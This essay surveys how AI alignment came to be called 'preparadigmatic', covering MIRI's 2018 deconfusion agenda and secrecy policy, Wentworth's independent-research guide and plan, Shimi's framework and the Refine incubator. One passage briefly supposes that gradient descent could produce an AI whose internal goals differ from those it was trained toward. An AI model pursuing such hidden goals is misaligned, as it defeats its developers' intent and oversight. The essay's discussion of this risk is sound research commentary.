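# The claim that AI alignment is "preparadigmatic" in later research programs: natural abstraction, Refine and PIBBSS

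## What a field without a paradigm is, and MIRI's case for deconfusion

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than the people who build them, to pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers do not agree on where to start, and some think they do not even agree on what the problem is. They call the field *preparadigmatic*, meaning that it has no paradigm, or shared set of questions, methods and standards, so each researcher has to argue for their own starting points.

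A researcher who accepts that alignment is preparadigmatic may spend years clarifying basic concepts before trying to build anything, and may ask funders to be patient about results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the best-known case for working this way in 2018. Three later efforts relied on the same claim. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who criticised MIRI's choice of questions, studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. The company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for researchers with new agendas. PIBBSS is a fellowship that brings people from other sciences into alignment.

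### Kuhn on science before its first paradigm

The vocabulary comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. Kuhn used the term "normal science" for what scientists do most of the time, which is research that builds on past achievements their community accepts, for a while, as its foundation. He called these achievements paradigms. They are impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and they leave plenty of problems to solve.

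Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in several senses, and readers still argue over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates a broad sense (everything a community shares, from theories to instruments to values) from a narrow one, the model solution that other scientists imitate. In the narrow sense, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and scientists judge proposed solutions against it. A field without a paradigm therefore has no agreed way of telling good work from bad.

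Kuhn's main example is optics before Newton. He wrote that students of light shared no single accepted view of it at any time between antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century. Some took light to be particles that bodies give off. Others took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and still others combined the medium with something the eye sends out. Each school relied on the observations its theory handled best, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. A writer on optics could not assume that readers shared his basic beliefs, so he rebuilt the field from its foundations, chose fairly freely which experiments to discuss, and often wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their contributions, but he thought the sum of their work was "something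 less than science".

Kuhn's account of electricity in the early eighteenth century is more detailed and shows how such a period ends. There were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group thought of electricity as a fluid. This theory explained many known cases of attraction and repulsion poorly, but it led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that at least two people developed independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar. His success was the best argument for his theory, which became the common paradigm even though it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped restating fundamentals and moved on to narrower, more exact work. Kuhn quoted Francis Bacon's remark here that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion."

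Kuhn wrote that paradigms win because they do better than their competitors at solving "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". A paradigm's success is partial, and at the start it is mostly a promise, but practitioners recognize the problems before the solution arrives. This is awkward for alignment researchers who hope to found a paradigm, because they disagree about, among other things, which problems are acute.

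### MIRI's argument

MIRI's first research agenda, in 2014, concerned agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and optimization are. In November 2018 MIRI published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post about a newer line of work and the reasoning behind both it and agent foundations. Several staff members wrote the post under the byline of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who endorsed all of it.

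Soares called the aim of all this research *deconfusion*, by which he meant something like making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Once somebody achieves it, others can learn it from them. His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700, he wrote, were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out, not because he was a better mathematician than those of 1700.

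Soares saw the same thing in the debate about AI risk. In 1998, he said, people who are now serious thinkers on the subject said things like "we could just unplug it", but twenty years later a fourteen-year-old could skip those mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He added that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the people warning about it had clarified their own concepts. The clearer concepts may have caused this change, but he offered no evidence that they did, and machine learning also advanced a great deal over the same years, which could explain much of it.

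MIRI argued that alignment needs deconfusion because, if people build AI smarter than themselves, it will bring enormous forces of optimization to bear on the world, and larger forces must be aimed more precisely. MIRI suspected that current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" could not support that precision, even when used carefully. Soares based this partly on introspection, saying that if someone pushed him to explain the two words, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense.

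Bensinger (2018) shared the post on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. John Maxwell commented there that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. Sometimes it meant finding the highest or lowest value of a function, as in mainstream machine learning, and sometimes it meant an agent pushing its environment toward what it prefers. Maxwell thought the two had little in common. If he was right, his comment gives a little outside support to Soares's belief that the word was confused, though MIRI's own usage caused some of the confusion.

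Soares thought AI developers could build powerful systems without clearing up such concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for genetic fitness, without any understanding to guide it, and the resulting brains pursue things that merely went along with fitness in the past, which is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Developers could likewise reach general intelligence through huge amounts of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections, and end up with a system whose internal goals differ from the ones they trained it toward. On this view, ordinary progress in AI does not require anyone to understand alignment, so somebody has to study it deliberately.

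Researchers in a field without a paradigm have to begin by saying what the problem is. Soares illustrated the difficulty with game-playing programs. Nobody worries that Deep Blue or AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because such a program reasons only about a board. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world while believing in a forest full of spirits, so it cannot require an accurate picture of physics. Soares did not have the answer and suspected that his questions were themselves confused. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle", he wrote, and nobody could yet name this one. He referred readers to an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about a civilisation that tries to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian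 mechanics.

MIRI compared its research to the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many phenomena using an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in three lines of mathematics, which others could then build on quickly. MIRI placed its own research at the Faraday stage and hoped for a similar distillation later, although most of its staff did not expect alignment to be condensed nearly as well.

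Kuhn also counted Maxwell's equations among his paradigms, but the analogy between Faraday and MIRI is weak in one respect. Faraday's intuitions were hard to transmit, but they led him to phenomena that could be observed in the laboratory. Maxwell therefore had something to formalise, and physicists had results to check the formalism against. MIRI in 2018 had private intuitions but, by its own account, very little to formalise or to check a formalism against.

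### Evidence, secrecy and their costs

As part of the new work, MIRI's staff were writing software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They were looking for alternatives to gradient descent, new foundations for optimization that developers could understand and align from the start, and for parts of cognition that could be made transparent. They had little interest in making existing systems more robust, because they believed an advanced AI built on similar principles would stay too opaque to align.

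MIRI acknowledged that outsiders would have to discern its progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. Soares wrote that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not name them there. He illustrated what he valued with an earlier result, logical induction, which is a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. He was excited less by any theorem in the paper than by the fact that nobody could write down such a theory a few years before. He also complained that AI has no venue for researchers to announce that they are a little less confused than they used to be, since the insight usually sounds obvious once somebody states it.

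That last observation is fair, but if a real gain in understanding looks obvious or useless to outsiders, they cannot easily tell that anything was gained.

MIRI then made most of its results private. Under the policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside the organisation unless somebody made an explicit decision to release it. The reasons were various:

- Staff were in a hurry and thought that explaining half-formed ideas would cost time and help few people.
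- Good concepts for aligning AI might also speed up the building of dangerous AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would.
- Researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions, without wondering how each idea would look or whether it was safe to share.

Soares compared two kinds of insight to explain when publishing research might endanger safety. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding error in a calculation, makes computation safer but not faster, so its discoverer could publish it without worry. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He could not say whether alignment concepts would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

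MIRI also listed the drawbacks of secrecy. It would be harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, and for prospective donors to know whether the work deserved support. Outside researchers would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights, and MIRI would lose their feedback. Secrecy would also bring social friction and overhead. MIRI planned to offset the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing others down, but Soares wrote that the remaining costs "will probably be paid in full".

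Readers who replied to Bensinger on LessWrong mostly accepted the reasoning but pointed out further drawbacks. Ben Pace called the policy very bad for building a field, but sensible for an organisation that wanted only to concentrate on research. A commenter planning a dissertation on related questions said it would be frustrating to spend it duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Maxwell cited NASA's practice of giving the same specification to three independent teams, on the theory that they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. He suggested that independent teams could catch a fatal flaw in an approach to alignment in the same way.

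### How Kuhn's word entered the argument

Soares made his case without invoking Kuhn, and his sections on the research, deconfusion and secrecy do not use the word "preparadigmatic". Other people connected the word with the argument, and an early instance predates the post by two years.

It came out of a dispute over how to evaluate MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had reviewed some of MIRI's papers and compared the output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called the comparison unfair. He argued that MIRI was giving technical framings to problems that had none, and that quick progress is much easier in an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one.

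Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, replied on 1 December 2016 and put the point in Kuhn's terms. Research, she wrote, starts as an inarticulate glimmer in one person's mind. It may become an intuition that a few officemates can share, then something that many people in the field read without agreeing on its value, and finally work whose value the field recognises. Much of it turns out to be a mirage at each stage. In a "preparadigm" field nothing reaches the final stage, and she thought AI safety was such a field. (MIRI's 2018 post quotes Salamon as well, on how most of MIRI's efforts would look inane to her without the concept of deconfusion.)

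Salamon also argued that preparadigmatic fields probably develop faster if researchers have secure funding that does not depend on an institution, come from varied disciplines, and do not have to shape their work to convince evaluators that it is useful enough to keep funding. Such evaluations are unreliable before a paradigm exists. She thought this security was worthwhile even if it made the median researcher less productive, because she expected most of the value to come from rare successes.

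Kuhn's chapters on early science describe how fields mature but don't say how funders should behave. Salamon drew that advice from his account. It has some force, because a panel in 1740 might well have refused to pay for bottling a fluid. But she also expected much early research to be a mirage, and a funder who stops asking for recognisable results needs another way to tell mirages from real progress.

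Cotton-Barratt objected that trying to explain work clearly improves it, because the attempt often shows researchers that they don't understand something they thought they did. Salamon agreed, but distinguished explaining research already under way from choosing research because it will be easy to explain. She wanted much more of the first than the second, and guessed that about half of MIRI's research effort went into clarity. Cotton-Barratt suspected that MIRI still did too little of it, or did it badly. He wanted its researchers to state their true reasons for each assumption, even if the reason was a "slightly incoherent intuition", so that other people could see which parts needed work. The 2018 policy instead made exposition a secondary priority.

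Salamon wanted to relax *ordinary evaluation*, which means judging research by what outsiders can check, and secrecy largely prevented it. The usual methods are dated targets, predictions, experiments, verified proofs, peer review and use by other researchers. Some of these depend on a paradigm more than others. Peer reviewers need shared standards, which a preparadigmatic field lacks by definition. A dated target only requires researchers to write down beforehand what they expect to have by when, and a mathematician can check a proof without caring about alignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even Kuhn thought scientists broadly agree on what they want from a theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research), although they disagree about how to apply and weigh these criteria.

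### MIRI's verdict in 2020

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2019, MIRI felt that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations for alignable AI, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it would work less on these directions because it had made less concrete progress than expected.

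The sequence of events is evidence against the advice to set concrete results aside. For at least a year, the researchers felt they were making more progress than their visible output showed, and the output turned out to be the more accurate measure. To MIRI's credit, it announced the failure publicly and fairly soon.

The verdict did not reject deconfusion itself. Soares wrote that part of the trouble was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left before somebody built artificial general intelligence. Many at MIRI still had hope for the underlying theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue it. Other conceptual work continued in public. MIRI singled out Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agency that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when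 the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses. The failure did not improve the leadership's opinion of other alignment researchers' work. In January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction.

MIRI had predicted that it would lose some funding and outside scrutiny. The loss of funding is hard to see in the 2020 accounts. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $903,000 and other donors about $1.1 million, and MIRI felt secure enough to hold no formal winter fundraiser. The loss of scrutiny is easier to see. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain is hard, or because the theory was wrong.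 These explanations have very different implications for anyone who wants to try something similar, but outsiders had little evidence for judging between them because the technical details were still private.

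## 2021: the claim becomes a case for independent research

The failure of MIRI's project did not settle whether alignment lacked a paradigm. In 2021, two researchers outside MIRI drew practical conclusions from the claim that it did. Adam Shimi, who later ran the Refine incubator, proposed a way to organise research while the field had no paradigm. John Wentworth argued that the lack of a paradigm made alignment an unusually good field for independent researchers, and explained how they could get paid for their work.

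### Shimi's framework

Shimi published his proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on alignment. He started from his own difficulty in working out where a new post there belonged. His best clues were the author's name and a few keywords, which connected the post to a known researcher or laboratory. Readers of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, don't need to know who wrote a paper. A paper there usually contains a familiar type of result, such as a new algorithm or a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain limit, and anyone trained in the field knows what that type of result contributes.

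He described the alignment problem as making AIs well-behaved, and deliberately kept both terms vague. "AIs" meant whatever AI systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" meant whatever people really want those systems to do. Researchers could then define these terms, explore what the definitions imply, or solve the problem they describe. Exploration is a separate activity because nobody sees all the consequences of a definition at once.

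Shimi compared research on "AIs" to natural science, because it studies physical systems that people build. He thought research on "well-behaved" was closer to theoretical computer science, which uses formal methods to study abstractions such as computation. One paper can contribute in more than one way. For example, the paper on logical induction both proposed a standard for reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics and showed that a reasoner could meet it. Shimi admitted that some work fell outside his scheme. His main example was Wentworth's research on abstraction, which he regarded as a more general building block.

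Shimi offered this framework so that paradigms could compete within it, because he thought it too early for the field to commit to one. Researchers could try to build a paradigm around a basic concept such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make a solution to alignment obvious. Shimi valued such work but thought it too slow to be the only plan. A field's first paradigm is seldom suited to the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, he wrote, and the succession of paradigms takes decades at best. Alternatively, researchers could fix the meaning of "AIs" and "well-behaved" immediately and work only within those assumptions. This would make progress easier to recognise, but they knew too little, especially about what "well-behaved" should mean, to tell whether that progress was useful. Under his framework, several sets of definitions could coexist, and some people could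 work on solutions while others worked on the definitions.

Readers liked the scheme but questioned whether it opposed a view people really held. One asked who had argued for a single paradigm, and Shimi replied that he had met the view only in private conversation. Another said people often complained that a preparadigmatic field was confusing, but doubted that anyone was urging it to settle on a paradigm soon. The first reader also pointed out that Shimi's framework was itself a step toward a paradigm, since a proposal for how all the pieces fit together makes research more organised. Shimi largely agreed, and said that an earlier draft had openly argued for making the field paradigmatic.

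The same reader asked what anyone should do differently as a result. Several people had already proposed candidate paradigms, and few readers treated any of them as final. Shimi answered that one could examine what each large proposal assumes about "AIs" and about "well-behaved", and so find out where the proposals really disagree. This is the most practical part of his framework because it makes authors state assumptions that other people can dispute, though it doesn't help anyone decide which assumptions are better. Shimi planned to test the framework with two colleagues by using it to review Alignment Forum posts, including some chosen because they fitted it badly. The reader warned that the outcome would depend on Shimi's own judgement of whether the framework had helped. Shimi said that this was why he had recruited colleagues who were less attached to it.

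### From missing frames to independence

Wentworth went further than Shimi and treated the missing paradigm as a reason to become an independent researcher. He posted *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) on LessWrong on 19 November 2021. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative interface to LessWrong, ranks the guide first among that month's posts by readers' votes. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and set his own research agenda. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant about a year later.

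He argues that researchers lack both answers about alignment and agency and the right *frames* for finding them. A frame is a way of describing a problem that settles what its parts are, what matters and what can be ignored. Finding the right frames is therefore a central part of the job. Since the existing frames seem inadequate, the field needs people who will come up with others and who are not committed to the strategies of senior researchers and established organisations. Independent researchers have an advantage because they have no such commitments.

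Anna Salamon had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, when she recommended secure funding that did not tie researchers to an institution. Wentworth turned the idea into advice for individuals. As he noted himself, he used "independent" to mean both being self-employed and choosing one's own problems. Someone may be self-employed and still follow a mentor's agenda. The argument from missing frames supports choosing one's own problems, which a tenured professor or an employee with a tolerant manager could also do. Wentworth argued for self-employment on other grounds, chiefly his low opinion of academic life and the ease of getting grants.

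Wentworth acknowledged that the freedom has drawbacks, and quoted Kuhn's passage on optics before Newton. That passage weakens the case for independence, since the writers it describes kept rebuilding their field for centuries without reaching a shared paradigm. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, later objected to the guide's use of Kuhn. The field's need for new frames is a reason for more people to work independently only if extra independent attempts make a good frame noticeably more likely in the time available. That may well be true, but Wentworth did not argue for it.

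Independence also doesn't guarantee novelty. Wentworth quoted a remark by Shimi that most people who try to go in a direction nobody has tried end up going in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. He advised researchers to use knowledge, or combinations of knowledge, that others in the field don't have. He himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he named evolutionary biology and user interface design as other rich sources. He warned that a newcomer who knew some programming and machine learning and read the usual blogs should not be surprised if an exciting idea turned out to be old. On this advice, new frames come mostly from unusual training, which a person can also have while working in a team.

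One commenter gave people entering the field the opposite advice. He wrote that researchers working alone take longer to produce good work, because intuition takes time to develop and a supervisor, even one from another subject, makes everything easier. He granted that some contributions might not suit standard journals while safety was preparadigmatic, but he wanted researchers to work directly on technical problems and make the field paradigmatic, so that it could attract academics. He mentioned well-known scientists elsewhere who stayed away because they found progress in AI safety hard to measure. His point about supervision is compatible with Wentworth's premise, since a field can lack good frames and still be a bad place for beginners to work alone.

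### What independent researchers owe their readers

Wentworth wrote that independent research involves a good deal of explanatory work. Because readers don't share a researcher's frames, the researcher must explain them at length, along with the tools, agenda, expected results and long-term vision. He thought the explanation should trace the intuitions that actually led to a decision, even if they are informal. In his view, this is how ideas spread through the field and may eventually form a paradigm, and how the researcher gets paid and receives useful replies. MIRI had started from much the same diagnosis in 2018 but made exposition a secondary priority. The contrast suggests that accepting the diagnosis does not require secrecy, which MIRI adopted for separate reasons.

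Researchers should also read widely enough to know which strategies have failed and to describe their own ideas in familiar terms. Above all, they should be able to answer what Wentworth called the Hamming questions, after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Hamming used to ask chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, then later which of them they were working on, and finally why they were working on something unimportant. Wentworth's questions for alignment researchers were what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. The most common mistake he saw in newcomers was having no idea what the main obstacles were or how their work would address them.

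The Hamming questions are a sensible filter, but they fit awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Hamming put them to chemists, who had a paradigm and could largely agree on what mattered. In alignment, by Wentworth's own account, nobody knows which questions are the most important, so a newcomer can offer only a considered guess, and readers have no settled list to compare it with. Wentworth seems to have accepted this, since he told applicants to assume that grantmakers care more about some plausible path to usefulness than about any position in the field's disputes. The questions can therefore show whether someone has a plan, but not whether the plan is right.

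Wentworth repeatedly asked for examples, and wanted them at the start of a post, before the general explanation, because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. He also told theorists to sketch possible empirical tests of their ideas, and experimenters to sketch the theory behind their experiments. This duty comes closer than the others to ordinary evaluation, because outsiders can hold an author to a test sketched in advance. But the author need not run the test, set a date for it or say which outcome would end the project.

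Another rule is to be honest about one's reasons. Wentworth complained that academics invent stories about how their research will help the world, and that nobody ever hires an economist or a statistician to check whether it is likely to. He argued that a justification invented after choosing a strategy does not make the strategy more correct, and that only the process that led to the choice counts. This is a good rule for researchers examining themselves, but it is harder for grantmakers to apply, because they see only what applicants write, and a clever applicant can invent an honest-sounding process as easily as a noble purpose.

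### Three ways to get a grant

Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) the best source of money for this kind of work. It decided on applications in about a month, and he spent about a day writing each of his. He reported a rough model of its decisions that he had from one of its managers, whom he calls Oli, with the warning that nobody at the fund had endorsed his summary. To win a grant for alignment research, an applicant usually needed one of the following:

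- an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a research strategy that isn't "bullshitted", which Wentworth called rare and difficult;
- a reference from somebody the fund managers know and trust, which in practice means the existing alignment community;
- public writing, typically posts and comments on LessWrong, that shows the same understanding and the same kind of strategy.

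He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing.

With an application, the fund managers judge an argument for work that nobody has done yet. With a reference, they rely on a colleague's opinion instead of forming their own. The colleague may have seen good results, but outsiders can't examine the opinion. References also favour people whom the community already understands, which is strange if the purpose is to find researchers who think differently from it.

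Public writing is open to much more scrutiny, because strangers can criticise it and anyone can see how the author responds. It could include a proof or an experiment, but according to Wentworth's guide, the fund managers look to it for signs of understanding and a real strategy, so they are still judging reasoning. The scrutiny is also patchy, so an author whose post gets no replies learns little about its quality. Wentworth noted that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, and suggested writing to them directly for feedback. An independent researcher warned in the comments that LessWrong can resemble a club for people who favour particular problems and styles of work, and that a good new idea might attract little interest there.

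None of these methods requires a result. Wentworth made the priority plain when a reader proposed to spend eight weeks trying to solve some part of AI safety, write up the results and then apply. He replied that "writing up your process is more important than writing up your results", and that doing so would make a mistaken rejection much less likely. (He also thought that twelve to sixteen weeks was more realistic.)

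Earlier in the same exchange he had given a reason for funding people this way. He had compared views with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed grant applications. The two disagreed about what mattered most in alignment and expected to rank projects very differently, but they guessed they would mostly agree on which projects deserved any money. While money was plentiful, each would fund a project that made sense under a view he considered plausible but probably wrong, because a few large successes would make up for the failures.

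This is a reasonable way to choose whom to fund first. Newcomers have few results to show, and a panel that insisted on its own frames would exclude new frames. But it depends on money being plentiful, as it was in 2021, when Wentworth reported that the LTFF complained of too few good projects. If money runs short, the managers have to rank the plausible projects, and Wentworth and Hubinger expected to disagree about the ranking.

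Funding many plausible projects also works only if somebody later finds out which ones succeeded. Wentworth had received several LTFF grants, yet he did not describe how the fund judged whether earlier grants had been worthwhile. He complained that nobody in academia checks whether research has its promised impact, and the same complaint applies to the procedure he described. One commenter's experience shows how much a funding decision could depend on the evaluator. He had blogged about his ideas in his spare time for about a year when the LTFF rejected his application and told him what was missing. While he was still working on that advice, the rejected application circulated among other funders, and one of them offered him a grant. A later reviewer thought the guide seemed about right, but wanted to hear from somebody who had started independent research because of it, or from grantmakers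 or senior researchers who had seen it influence newcomers.

### What Wentworth meant by fundamental confusion

The guide explains how to work in a field without the right frames but says little about what would count as having them. Wentworth gave an answer the following month in *The Plan* (2021), a question-and-answer account of his strategy. He planned to sort out "fundamental confusions" about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He put the chance of this working in time at better than even, although his median guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was ten to fifteen years.

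By fundamental confusion he meant that researchers thinking about agency or alignment do not know:

- which questions are the most important to ask;
- which approximations work;
- what they must pay attention to and what they can safely ignore;
- how to divide the problem, or the system, into parts.

People can make up answers to all of these, but Wentworth complained that the available answers seem unlikely to generalise. An approximation may work for one class of neural networks but fail for bacteria or the next kind of AI. Researchers may know several ways alignment could fail without knowing which of these problems will resolve on their own. Wentworth contrasted this with launching satellites, where engineers know the main subproblems and can be fairly confident that their way of dividing up the work will suit the next mission too.

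This definition is more useful than Soares's description of deconfusion as no longer talking nonsense, because people can observe a frame failing on a new kind of system, whereas Soares's test depends mostly on how a conversation goes. Wentworth also listed problems that researchers with the right frames should be able to solve, and outsiders would recognise success on problems of this kind. Given a physical system, the researchers should be able to identify any agents in it and what those agents are optimising for. Given a trained neural network, they should be able to work out what objective it has learned and compare that with its training objective.

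The harder question is how widely a frame has to generalise before it counts. Wentworth asked whether *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world or anything like a goal. He thought this mattered even for people who only want to align neural networks, because a theory of agents in general would still apply if future AI looked very different from the systems of 2021. The value of that generality depends on how likely such surprises are and how much work the theory takes to develop, and he estimated neither. A commenter raised a more basic worry. He saw no difference in kind between bacteria that move toward sugar and vapour bubbles in boiling water, which can be said to "maximise their volume". If he was right, it may be hard to exclude anything from a theory wide enough to treat a bacterium as an agent.

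### Gliders and the Moon

Many AI researchers would respond to this confusion by building something, measuring how aligned it is, and improving it step by step. Wentworth argued that this can't work yet, because iteration only works if engineers can tell when a change has brought them closer to the goal. A company that tests many versions of its website won't become profitable if it measures the wrong thing. He agreed that people can invent measures of alignment, but argued that improving an AI's score on them won't bring anyone much closer to a safe general intelligence, just as increasing the range of gliders won't get anyone to the Moon.

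Improving a measure that has nothing to do with the goal is wasted effort, but the argument against iteration in alignment also needs the claim that every measure now available is of this kind. We know that glider range is the wrong measure because we understand enough about flight and space to know that a glider needs air. Wentworth's premise is that nobody understands alignment in that way. Researchers too confused to tell when they are making progress would also struggle to be sure that they are making none. Wentworth said there were strong arguments that most current answers would fail to generalise, but he sketched them only briefly, and they give reason to distrust present measures without showing that those measures are useless.

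His argument also assumes that the measure is fixed, but engineers often discover what is wrong with a measure by working with it, and then change it. Wentworth partly accepted this. He expected engineering to be central to clearing up confusion, and cited the failed attempts to build amplifiers that led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. But he opposed repeated tinkering with alignment schemes themselves. He compared himself to someone who wants to build the tallest possible skyscraper and studies metals and loaded beams instead of stacking stone towers. His own equivalent was a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would reliably find the high-level concepts, such as trees, in a trained network or a simulated world and report them in a standard form.

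The thermometer has the same problem as the measures Wentworth distrusted. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner asked how anyone would know that the "trees" the device found in an AI were roughly what people mean by trees. Somebody would have to validate the instrument, presumably by trying it, finding errors and trying again. The project can still be a good one, because people can check a claim about trees far more easily than a claim about whether a superhuman AI shares their values. But the need for validation means that studying foundations differs only in degree from iterating on imperfect measures.

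Wentworth was stricter about practice than MIRI had been. He wrote of a *theory-practice gap* between a theorem about idealised systems and a method that works on real ones. He counted crossing it as part of becoming less confused, because if a theory does not work in practice, "then we're still confused". He expected crossing the gap to take most of the effort, but thought that only the first few crossings would be very hard. He compared this to transistors, where further devices came much more easily once one type worked. His dated predictions included a demonstration of working algorithms in the first half of 2022 and a workable paradigm within about five years.

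His fallback plan is less secure. If general AI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop clearing up confusion and assemble a solution from the best understanding available. This would work only if people saw the deadline that far ahead and could turn partial theory into a working system in time. By his own account, however, that step takes most of the effort, and the first attempts are the hardest. One commenter added that outsiders would need time to attack the solution and find its flaws, and that whoever built the first general AI might have no contact with alignment researchers or might not accept their ideas.

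### Did MIRI ask the wrong questions?

MIRI had studied agency for years and made slow progress, so Wentworth had to explain why he would do better. In *The Plan*, he answered that MIRI had asked "not-quite-the-right-questions, in not-quite-the-right-ways". Its researchers had mainly asked how to build an AI with certain desirable properties, such as values that stay the same when the AI modifies itself, rather than what agents in general are like, including cats, markets, organisations and bacteria. One of their projects concerned decision theories for agents that reason by formal proof, and Wentworth wrote that nobody would choose this as the best way to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions.

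Wentworth's main example was MIRI's work on "tiling agents", the problem of describing agents that make copies of themselves. He thought it looked like a starting point for a model of evolution. A researcher could let the copies differ slightly from their parents, work out what should happen over generations, and compare the result with nature. MIRI had instead set the problem up with formal systems that prove things about their successors. That suited an AI whose guarantees must survive self-modification, but it made the comparison with biology hard to see.

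This is the strongest part of Wentworth's argument because it ties the choice of questions to whether the answers can be proved wrong. Biology, economics and machine learning contain plenty of existing agents, and a theory meant to cover them all has to match their behavior. In 2018, MIRI could offer outsiders mostly abstract arguments. But Wentworth assumed that one theory fits all these agents and also the kind of AI that worries people, and he supported this only with examples. If an AI becomes dangerous mainly through its ability to reason about and improve itself, simpler agents such as bacteria, which don't think about their own design, may lack the feature that matters.

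Scott Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, disputed the history. He divided MIRI's research into three periods, beginning in 2001, 2014 and 2017, with almost entirely different people in each. He thought all three groups had been aiming at roughly the same theory of agents as Wentworth, and that the papers made the work look more focused on AI than the underlying ideas were. Wentworth answered that such a theory had been in the background but had rarely determined what MIRI worked on. Their disagreement narrowed to self-reference. MIRI had concentrated on agents that reason about themselves, while Wentworth expected that problem to be much easier once researchers understood simpler agents.

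Garrabrant then argued that MIRI's target was similar enough to Wentworth's that Wentworth should lower his expectations at least as much as if MIRI had pursued his exact goal for half as long. He called this a modest correction, because over the previous decade MIRI had employed on average only about four researchers in the area whose progress outsiders could see. Half of that record is roughly twenty person-years of work. Wentworth replied that this all sounded right, and that a large part of his better-than-even odds came from work he expected other people to do, with MIRI's agent foundations team at the top of the list.

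## 2022: Refine tries to produce researchers with new agendas

In 2021 Adam Shimi wanted several sets of definitions to compete while alignment lacked a paradigm, and he soon had a chance to act on that view. He joined Conjecture, an alignment start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded in London with venture capital. Its founding notice of April 2022, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, mentions him among the early staff who had previously been independent researchers. He then used money from the LTFF to set up Refine, a three-month incubator for people who would go on to pursue their own alignment agendas.

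### Variety before clarity

Refine was for *conceptual alignment research*, which is work on what the alignment problem is and how to describe it, mostly through argument and mathematics. Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022). He saw no existing approach that looked like a full solution, especially if powerful AI arrived soon, so he wanted many more people to attack the problem from many more angles. He also appealed to history, writing that important discoveries in difficult circumstances come from many different attempts that each reveal a bit of evidence, which somebody may unify at the end, rather than from a lone genius who sees through the irrelevant details. For examples, he referred readers to two books on the history and philosophy of science, Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* and Adrian Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*.

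Shimi called an approach a *productive mistake* if it doesn't solve the problem but other researchers can build on it. One example is the fluid theory of electricity, which led electricians to the Leyden jar.

Shimi wanted many people to commit to ideas that were probably wrong and find out where each one failed, whereas MIRI's plan for deconfusion was for a small group to clarify the basic concepts first, mostly in private. Bacon's preference for error over confusion fits Refine better than it fits MIRI.

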